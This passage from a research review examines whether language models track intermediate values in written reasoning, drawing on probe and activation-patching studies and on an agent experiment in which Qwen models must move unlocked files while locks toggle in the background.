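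Even if the network computed everything the classifier reads out, the result concerns the plan, not the numbers. A model can encode that it needs B before C without encoding that B is 7. The question also contains everything needed to work out the plan, so a classifier that traced the dependencies through the text could score perfectly. These measurements involve no edits to written values, so they can't show whether the model would detect a wrong one.

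### Answers that probes can read in advance

The clearest evidence for early answers comes from yes-or-no questions. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks: spotting anachronisms, judging whether behavior is acceptable, judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and deciding whether a conclusion follows from its premises. They probed the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. To build the probe, they subtracted the average activations for questions the model went on to answer "no" from the average for questions it went on to answer "yes". They then scored new questions by how closely their activations pointed in the resulting direction.

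The table gives the probe's AUC, for which guessing would score 0.5, and one model's accuracy with and without written reasoning:

| Task | AUC across the five models | Gemma 2 9B, answering at once | Gemma 2 9B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Acceptable behavior | 0.993–0.998 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

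The probes were most accurate on the tasks where reasoning helped the models least. Logical deduction is the task most similar to multi-step arithmetic, and the models seem to work out much of the answer to it while writing.

A probe's accuracy could come partly from the wording of the question. A sentence that puts a telephone in ancient Rome contains strong clues to its label, and a classifier trained only on the text might also predict the label from them. Cox and colleagues shuffled the (A) and (B) options so the probe couldn't rely on the letter, but this doesn't remove clues in the question. They think the probe's direction represents a general concept such as "implausible", which determines the answer in context, rather than the answer itself.

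To test whether the direction affects the model's output, they added it to the activations at every token after the prompt. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than adding a random perpendicular direction of the same length. Sometimes the model then gave a false premise that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases it gave true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

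The edit also affected the tokens where the model wrote its final answer, so it may only have made "yes" or "no" more likely there, rather than changing an answer formed earlier. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which happened. In a model trained specifically for reasoning, their probes had some success, but the edits rarely changed the answer.

An older forum post, *measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought*, found little sign that small models anticipated the answers to multiple-choice questions, though its author calls the experiments preliminary. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) decoded whether the reasoning would succeed, rather than the answer. A model might represent that a problem is easy without having solved it, so this is not evidence that the model had the answer early.

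None of these results shows that a model tracks intermediate values. A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information, while the three values in the arithmetic problem must be exact, and each constrains the next.

### Changing the values that the model writes

Suppose a researcher changes the model's first step to "B = 3 + 4 = 9" and lets the model continue. If it writes "C = 9 × 2 = 18", it used the written value. If it writes 14, it used a value it had computed earlier or worked out again from the question.

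Using activation patching, Kudo and colleagues found that each step depends on the most recently written value. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by changing the text. Replacing written intermediate values with random ones changed the models' final output in multiplication of long numbers and in dynamic programming, which fills in a table by computing each entry from earlier ones.

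To multiply 23 × 14, a model might write 92 for 23 × 4 and 230 for 23 × 10, then add them to get 322. If it uses the values it wrote, changing 92 to 95 should change its answer to 325. Zhu and colleagues describe the values as only "partially mutable", so an edit doesn't always change the answer as expected. They also found that models did just as well without the tokens that held no results, and that the intermediate values could be written in other forms. This agrees with the results from the small permutation networks, which needed the last state and the next input but no explanation connecting them.

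As with the false statements about the lamp, a model that writes 18 after the edit may still have computed 7, or even 14, while reading the question. The edit tests only whether that earlier result or the written 9 determines what the model writes next.

Cox and colleagues' experiments with replaced reasoning show how the two can come apart, although only for final answers. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. When they replaced the reasoning with "...", no more than 20 percent of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations. The models could therefore usually answer without their reasoning. But when they inserted reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. This was also the task on which probes could predict the answers almost perfectly in advance. The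 models usually had what they needed to answer correctly, and they still followed a false text. (The next section covers a similar swap of an agent's reasoning.)

The same pairing would make a good test for arithmetic. A researcher could select problems where a probe reads 7 at the question mark, then change the written 7 to 9 in those problems. If the models still continued with 18, they would have computed the true value but not used it. If they continued with 14 more often than in problems where the probe found nothing, the early value would have some influence. Kudo and colleagues' figures suggest that Qwen2.5-7B would provide enough problems to test B, but far fewer in which the model had already computed a two-step value.

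Leaving values out of the text has produced mixed results. Pan and colleagues describe two studies of this. In one, by Pfau and colleagues (2024), models solved complex problems while writing only dots. In the other, Bharadwaj (2024) used the logit lens to recover the missing steps from the deeper layers. Zhang and colleagues also used probes to find permutation states that the text had skipped. But the networks studied by He and colleagues, which were trained on texts that always supplied the states, failed without them.

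## Agents that must keep track of which files are locked

In the arithmetic problems, a value stayed correct once the model had worked it out. An *agent* is a language model that issues commands and reads the results as text. Other programs can change the files it works with at any time, so statements in its context can become outdated. Mouseli and Moayedi built a small file system to study this. Their preprint reports the agent's answers to questions about the files, the commands it issues, and what probes can read in its activations.

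### Locks that change without a stated result

The file system contains alpha.log, beta.log, gamma.log and report.txt. Each file is in /logs or /archive, and each is locked or unlocked. The agent must move every unlocked log file to /archive, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end. It gives one command per turn and has at most eight turns.

The first message shows whether each file is locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles a random file between locked and unlocked. A message identifies the file but not its new state. Each file is like the lamp with its switch, except that the agent can use a turn to run a command that shows whether one file is locked. The history always determines which files are locked, and a short program that replays it gets every file right.

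The agents were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each of which can use the same weights either to reason in writing before a command or to give the command immediately. The researchers also varied how much of the agent's earlier output stayed in the prompt: the commands alone, the commands and the short notes the agent had written around them, or the commands, notes and reasoning. The system's messages always stayed in the prompt.

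### Fresh reasoning and earlier reasoning

The main measure is the *violation rate*, the percentage of attempted moves and deletions that broke a lock. It counts only attempts on files still in /logs, which would have succeeded if the file had been unlocked. Mouseli and Moayedi ran 500 episodes per condition with Qwen3-8B and 300 with Qwen3.5-9B:

| Model | No reasoning, commands kept | Reasoning, commands kept | Reasoning, notes kept | Reasoning, everything kept |
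|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.2% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 3.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from reasoning just before the command. For Qwen3-8B, fresh reasoning lowered the rate by 20.9 points, and keeping the earlier reasoning as well lowered it by only another 0.5 points. Qwen3-8B also completed the task in 76 percent of episodes with reasoning and 44 percent without, so the agents did not lower the rate by avoiding the task. Keeping the earlier reasoning helped Qwen3.5-9B complete the task, mainly because the model then left report.txt locked more often.

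Qwen3-8B looked up a file's lock about three times per episode without reasoning and about 1.5 times with it, so the agents without reasoning did not fail because they checked too little.

No agent in these conditions broke a lock before the first toggle. Afterwards, the agents without reasoning broke locks even on files whose opening value was still true, in 12.8 percent of attempts for Qwen3-8B and 10.1 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. Outdated values therefore can't explain all of the violations. The announcements may also make agents worse at using facts that have not changed, though the researchers did not test this.

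### Answers about current and outdated values

To test what the models could report about a lock, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and asked about each of the four files. They compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$s_f = \log p(\text{locked}) - \log p(\text{unlocked})$$

They evaluated this score by its AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for the flattery classifiers. Here it is the chance that a random locked file scores higher than a random unlocked one. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every locked file below every unlocked one gives 0.

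Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.87 over all files. The AUROC was 0.99 for files whose last written value was still correct, but 0.28 for files where an odd number of toggles had made that value wrong.

A model that had merely lost track of the toggled files would score about 0.5, so a score well below that means the answers tended toward the outdated value. The two groups are not perfectly matched, because outdated values occur later in the episodes than current ones, and in different episodes. But greater difficulty alone should move the score toward 0.5, not below it.

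When the prompt included the model's own reasoning, AUROC on outdated values rose to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B but stayed at 0.56, close to chance, for Qwen3.5-9B. Even the 0.77 is not clear evidence that the model counted toggles, because a model that reversed the written value after any toggle would also do well. That shortcut would fail on files whose toggles cancel out, but the analysis leaves these out because there were only 38 such cases for one model and 61 for the other.

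The researchers also reversed every visible statement of a file's lock. Measured against the original locks, Qwen3-8B's AUROC for beta.log was 0.93 before the reversal and 0.17 after it. For alpha.log, it was 0.88 before and 0.24 after. This confirms that the answers depend on the written values, but it doesn't distinguish copying from tracking. A model that tracked every toggle would also reverse its answers, because the same toggles leave a file in the opposite final state if it starts locked instead of unlocked.

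### One toggle, two opening values

A cleaner test used pairs of prompts that differed only in the opening lock of one log file. In each pair, the history announced exactly one toggle of that file and gave no other information about its lock. A second set of pairs, drawn from the same pools of prompts, had no toggle of the file. The table shows how many times the agents moved the file when they answered without reasoning:

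| Opening value | Qwen3-8B, no toggle (122 pairs) | Qwen3-8B, one toggle (122) | Qwen3.5-9B, no toggle (303) | Qwen3.5-9B, one toggle (303) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | 22 | 17 | 102 | 98 |
| Locked | 6 | 4 | 16 | 13 |

After one toggle, the file that started unlocked is locked, so the agent should never move it, and the file that started locked is now safe to move. Both models behaved almost as if the toggle had not happened.

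The toggle announcement still removed most of the opening value's effect on the models' answers, but it did not replace that value with the correct one. In Qwen3-8B, changing the opening value from "unlocked" to "locked" shifted $s_f$ by 9.04 toward "locked" when there was no toggle. After a toggle, the same change should have shifted $s_f$ toward "unlocked", but it still shifted it toward "locked", by 1.25. In Qwen3.5-9B, the shift fell from 2.83 to 0.22.

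An outdated value influenced what the agents did more than what they answered. Without a toggle, the opening value made a difference of 9.63 to the log-probability that Qwen3-8B would move the file. After a toggle, the difference was 6.18. For Qwen3.5-9B, the differences were 2.76 and 1.81. About two thirds of the effect therefore remained after a toggle in both models.

Reasoning helped the two models in different ways. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 4 of the 122 prompts where the file was now locked and 37 of the 122 where it was now unlocked, which suggests that it usually worked out the toggle's result. Qwen3.5-9B's forbidden moves fell from 98 to 7, but its permitted moves went from 13 to 12, and it did not check the file more often. Reasoning made it more cautious about toggled files without making it much better at determining whether they were locked, which fits its AUROC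 of 0.56.

### Probes compared with the text

The model's activations might encode a lock state that its answers without reasoning don't reveal, so Mouseli and Moayedi trained linear probes on Qwen3-8B's residual stream at the last token before the model starts to write. They also tested three methods that use only the text: a word-count classifier (TF-IDF), a rule that returns the last written value, and the program that replays the history. The scores are *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on locked and unlocked files, so guessing gives 0.5.

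| Method | Three log files | report.txt | All four files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Word counts | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Last written value | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Replay of the history | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 95 percent interval for the difference between the probes and the word counts runs from −0.4 to 3.7 points, so there may be no difference. On the log files, the probes did no better than the copying rule. They beat that rule on report.txt, but so did the word counts, so beating it doesn't require a computed state. The probes' accuracy was 0.92 to 0.96 immediately after the text gave the value, but only 0.55 to 0.70 five turns later.

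The researchers then refitted the probes and sorted the test cases the same way as the answers. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.97 on current values, but between 0.47 and 0.69 on outdated ones. No layer averaged above 0.61 across the four files on outdated values. In the early layers of Qwen3.5-9B, the probes scored well below chance on outdated values, as expected if they were detecting the word written in the context.

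The pairs with one toggle show how this changes with depth. The researchers counted how often a classifier scored "locked" higher for the version in which the file was now locked. A classifier using word counts did so in all of the pairs without a toggle and none of the toggled pairs. This is inevitable, because the two versions differ only in the opening word and the classifier always responds to that word in the same way. In Qwen3-8B, the probes chose correctly in 11 percent of toggled pairs at layer 8, 51 percent at layer 20, and 39 percent at layer 32. In Qwen3.5-9B, the highest figure was 65 percent, from only 65 pairs. So the probes mostly follow the outdated word in the early layers and are closer to guessing in the middle and later layers.

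The activations may still contain the current lock state, even though the probes didn't find it. As in the lamp example, the probes were linear and were trained on cases where copying the last written value is right about three quarters of the time. They also examined only the last token, but a record of whether alpha.log is locked might be at the message that announces its toggle. The results do rule out the idea, which the 0.79 might have suggested, that Qwen3-8B visibly keeps an accurate list of locks when it chooses a command.

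### A correct table just before the command

If the only problem were that the models can't work out the locks, writing the current locks into the prompt should solve it. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this by inserting an accurate table of every file's lock and location immediately before the command, with no reasoning. They compared it with the model's own reasoning, with a row of dots as long as that reasoning, and with reasoning the model had written in a different episode. Each condition used the same 400 prompts per model. The violation figures give the number of violations, the number of attempts and the resulting rate:

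| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B, AUROC | Qwen3-8B, violations | Qwen3.5-9B, AUROC | Qwen3.5-9B, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87 | 21 of 43 (49%) | 0.76 | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots | 0.85 | 27 of 58 (47%) | 0.75 | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 0.57 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 0.60 | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Correct table | 1.00 | 32 of 101 (32%) | 1.00 | 20 of 128 (16%) |
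| Own reasoning | 0.94 | 3 of 52 (6%) | 0.79 | 2 of 46 (4%) |

With the table, both models answered questions about the locks almost perfectly, as expected when they could copy the answers. But 32 percent of Qwen3-8B's attempted moves and deletions broke a lock, often on a file that the table listed as locked. With its own reasoning, 6 percent did, although its answers about the locks were less accurate.

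The table also changed which commands the models chose. With the table, Qwen3-8B no longer needed to check locks. It checked a lock in 18 of the 400 prompts, compared with 155 without the table, and moved a file in 148, compared with 79. Because it moved files more often, the number of violations rose from 21 to 32 even though the violation rate fell.

A model can therefore have a correct written state, report it easily, and still not act on it. This differs from not tracking the state, but a researcher who recorded only the commands could confuse the two. The test doesn't rule out that computing the locks is part of why reasoning helps, because the table also changes the form of the prompt. It also can't show whether the models still tracked the locks internally when the table was present, because the table's values were all correct and the researchers did not probe the activations in this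 condition.

The agents' own notes give a similar result. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, keeping its earlier notes reduced violations from 18 to 6 in 400 decisions. For Qwen3.5-9B, violations fell from 39 to 4, partly because it attempted fewer moves. Keeping only the sentences that mentioned lock status but no action left 14 violations for Qwen3-8B and 24 for Qwen3.5-9B. Keeping only those that mentioned both, such as "beta.log is unlocked, so I will move it", left 9 and 8. This suggests that stating a file's lock status helps more when the text also connects it to an action, although the difference is clear only for Qwen3.5-9B and the sentences were sorted by keyword.

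### Notes that go out of date

Notes can also mislead an agent when something changes after they are written. To measure this, Mouseli and Moayedi used 150 moments per model when the agent's last note about a file had correctly stated whether it was locked and nothing had changed since. They gave the agent the same prompt with and without an announcement that the background job had just toggled that file's lock. In most cases, they had added the announcement themselves. They also varied whether the notes stayed in the prompt and whether the agent reasoned first.

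In 75 of these moments, the note listed the file as unlocked and the toggle locked it. These are the numbers of times that the agents moved or deleted the file:

| Condition | Qwen3-8B, no toggle | Qwen3-8B, after the toggle | Qwen3.5-9B, no toggle | Qwen3.5-9B, after the toggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, no notes | 10 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| No reasoning, notes kept | 36 | 31 | 33 | 17 |
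| Reasoning, no notes | 36 | 19 | 46 | 13 |
| Reasoning, notes kept | 52 | 21 | 40 | 1 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file 10 times when its notes were missing and 31 times when they were present but outdated. Qwen3.5-9B showed no such increase.

The note made Qwen3-8B more likely to move the file even when there was no toggle, raising the number of moves from 10 to 36, so an increase in moves after a toggle does not by itself show that the model stopped taking the toggle into account. To separate these effects, the researchers measured how much the announcement changed the agent's behavior in the right direction, which means fewer moves of a file that became locked and more moves of one that became unlocked. Over all 150 moments, keeping the notes raised this measure by 0.09 for Qwen3-8B when it acted without reasoning, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.16. For Qwen3.5-9B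 the change was 0.03, and the interval included zero. The notes therefore did not make either model less responsive to the toggle.

The measure may have been low when the notes were missing because an agent that rarely moves files leaves little room for a toggle to reduce its moves. The prompts without notes also still contained older statements from the system about the lock, so the comparison is between more and less written state, not between written state and none.

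Reasoning increased the response to the toggle by 0.26 in Qwen3-8B and 0.21 in Qwen3.5-9B when the notes were kept, but it did not eliminate the errors. One of the researchers read all 21 reasoning texts after which Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file. Each text ended with the wrong conclusion that the file was unlocked, and in every case the file had been toggled before. In 11 of them, the model had written that the job toggled the file "again".

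To see whether the model was confusing the two announcements, the researchers labeled each event with the command it followed and told the model that different lines were different events. The labels contained no lock values. In a new run, these changes cut Qwen3-8B's forbidden moves from 26 to 13 and raised its correct moves of newly unlocked files from 16 to 26. They had no clear effect when the model acted without reasoning. At least some of the remaining mistakes therefore came from misreading the history while reasoning, not from trusting the old note.

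### Reasoning written for the opposite lock

The previous section described how Cox and colleagues reversed models' answers by giving them reasoning with a mistake. Mouseli and Moayedi made a similar exchange between two histories that differed only in the opening lock of one log file. Nothing after the opening message mentioned that lock, so the written value was still true. The model first wrote its own reasoning for each history. The researchers then gave each history the reasoning written for the other and let the model choose a command. The table shows how often it moved the file:

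| Lock in the history | Reasoning in the prompt | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | None | 4 | 9 |
| Locked | Written for locked | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | Written for unlocked | 43 | 41 |
| Unlocked | None | 18 | 31 |
| Unlocked | Written for locked | 0 | 0 |
| Unlocked | Written for unlocked | 45 | 41 |

Both models followed the reasoning almost every time. In all but at most two pairs, changing the lock in the history while keeping the reasoning in the prompt the same did not change whether the model moved the file. The true value was in the opening message, so the models did not need to compute anything to notice the conflict.

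The history still had some influence. With reasoning written for a locked file, Qwen3-8B's log-probability of moving the file rose from −29.3 to −21.8 when the history was changed from locked to unlocked. Replacing the reasoning as well raised it to −12.1. The model's computation therefore still contained information about the true lock state, but its effect was usually too weak to change the command. The same may be true of the permutation networks and pretrained models that continued from a false written state, although Zhang and colleagues and Xin measured only which state came next.

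The researchers repeated the exchange on histories in which the file's lock had been toggled once. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 4 of 122 pairs with its own reasoning and in 39 with reasoning written for an unlocked file. For Qwen3.5-9B, the count rose from 7 to 12 of 303 pairs. The exchange had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B because its reasoning about toggled files seldom led to a move even without the exchange.

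A full exchange replaces the stated lock along with every plan and conclusion, so the researchers also tried changing only the explicit statements, for example from "beta.log: locked" to "beta.log: unlocked". As a control, they put the same words in capital letters, which had almost no effect. Changing the statements moved the models' answers about the lock toward the new value and raised the log-probability of the forbidden move by about a quarter as much as the full exchange did. However, none of the edited texts led a model to move the locked file.

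One edited text listed alpha.log as unlocked but still contained the instruction not to touch it. Such leftovers may explain why the commands did not change, though some unedited statements of the lock and the original history also remained. This limits what the full exchange shows about written state. The models acted on a text that contained a false lock value, but the false value alone was not enough to change their commands.

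### Where the answer and the command get the lock

The answers and the commands have come apart several times so far, and activation patching offers a possible reason. Mouseli and Moayedi again used pairs of histories that differed in one opening lock. They ended each history either with the question about the lock or with the cue for a command, and the model did not reason first. The activations on the shared history were therefore identical in both cases. The researchers then copied activations from the locked version into the unlocked one and calculated the *recovered fraction*:

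$$R = \frac{x_{\text{patched}} - x_{\text{unlocked}}}{x_{\text{locked}} - x_{\text{unlocked}}}$$

Here $x$ is either $s_f$ or the log-probability of moving the file. A value of 1 means the patch reproduced the whole difference between the two versions, and 0 means it had no effect.

Patching middle-layer activations affected the answer most at the words of the question, where it recovered up to 0.72 in Qwen3-8B and 0.75 in Qwen3.5-9B. Patching the history, except for the opening lock word, recovered at most 0.19 and 0.06 for the answer, but up to 0.57 and 0.39 for the command.

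So the question seems to make the model look up the lock in the opening message, much as CodeLlama-13B looked up the contents of a box. For the command, some of the information about the lock had already moved to other tokens in the history. A further test on separate pairs found some of this information at later mentions of the file's name, even though the text there did not mention the lock again. In Qwen3-8B, patching these mentions recovered 0.15 more than patching the same number of mentions of other files. In Qwen3.5-9B, it recovered 0.11 more.

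This resembles the record that Tang and colleagues looked for at the box numbers and did not find. But the lock in these pairs never changed after the opening message, so the patching shows that the models carry a written value forward but doesn't show whether they update it.

The researchers wanted to repeat the experiment on files with one toggle, using pairs in which both the answer and the command followed the current lock, but they found none for Qwen3-8B and only three for Qwen3.5-9B. They instead studied pairs in which both followed the outdated opening value, 53 for one model and 47 for the other. For these pairs, a high recovered fraction means that the patch reproduced the model's mistake. For the command, patching the rest of the history recovered up to 0.81 in Qwen3-8B and 0.86 in Qwen3.5-9B. For the answer, patching the question again recovered the most, 0.74 and 0.83 respectively.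 The outdated value therefore reached both outputs by much the same routes as a current one.

Probes were a poor guide to these routes. At the end of the question, a linear probe decoded whether the file was locked with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 in the later layers of Qwen3-8B, but patching only along the probe's direction recovered at most 0.02 of the difference in the answer. Patching along the average difference between locked and unlocked versions recovered nearly as much as patching the whole vector. In this experiment, the question came after the agent's reply, which could mention the lock, so the probe's high score may partly reflect copying.

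The directions that controlled the answer had almost no effect on the command, recovering at most 0.02 at the last token before it. A correct answer to a question about a file is therefore weak evidence of what the agent will use when it acts. This doesn't prove that the models store the lock twice, because the answer is a single word, the command is three tokens long, and the two follow different text.

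### Other models and larger settings

All of these results come from testing two models from one developer on a file system with four files. The full history always stayed in the prompt, and earlier reasoning might matter more if the agent's software shortened or removed that history. The comparison between acting with and without reasoning doesn't hold the amount of computation fixed, so it can't show that a lack of sequential steps causes the errors.

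Within the Qwen3 family, reasoning lowered the violation rate in models ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In episodes twice as long, with seven toggles instead of three, Qwen3-8B broke a lock in 29.1 percent of attempts without reasoning and 6.4 percent with it.

More capable models from other developers make a related mistake. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) gave agents questions to answer from a set of files. As soon as an agent had read an altered passage, the test program restored the original text. Claude Sonnet 5's answer then matched the restored files in 20 of 40 tasks, GLM 5.2's in 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's in 24. All three models were right in all 40 when the files did not change.

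The agents in that first test had no sign that anything had changed. When the software added an alert naming the modified file, the numbers rose only to 26, 23 and 31, although the agents could have read the file again. The alert did not include the new text, so the agents could not have worked it out by tracking state internally. These failures show that capable models rely on outdated text even after a warning, but they don't test whether the models can compute a new state from a history.

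### Whether the written value causes the errors

The AUROC of 0.28 and the pairs with one toggle are good evidence that an outdated value influences what these models answer and do. They don't show that the models would have tracked the lock if nobody had written it down, because the prompt stated the opening locks in every condition that Mouseli and Moayedi tested. A model that is bad at applying toggles would also fall back on the last value it can find. In the permutation problems, the models that had to answer without written steps often failed after a few updates, even though they had no copy of the current state to rely on.

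Researchers can't just delete the opening value, because the toggles alone don't determine whether the file is locked. They could instead give it indirectly, for instance by stating that alpha.log starts in the same lock state as beta.log and giving the value only for beta.log. They could then compare how well the model handles a toggle of alpha.log in this version and in one that states its opening value outright. If the model followed the toggle better without a written value for alpha.log, that would be evidence that the written value interferes. If it did worse, the cause could be the extra step of working out the opening value, so researchers would also need to ask about alpha.log before any toggle to confirm that the model had done this correctly.
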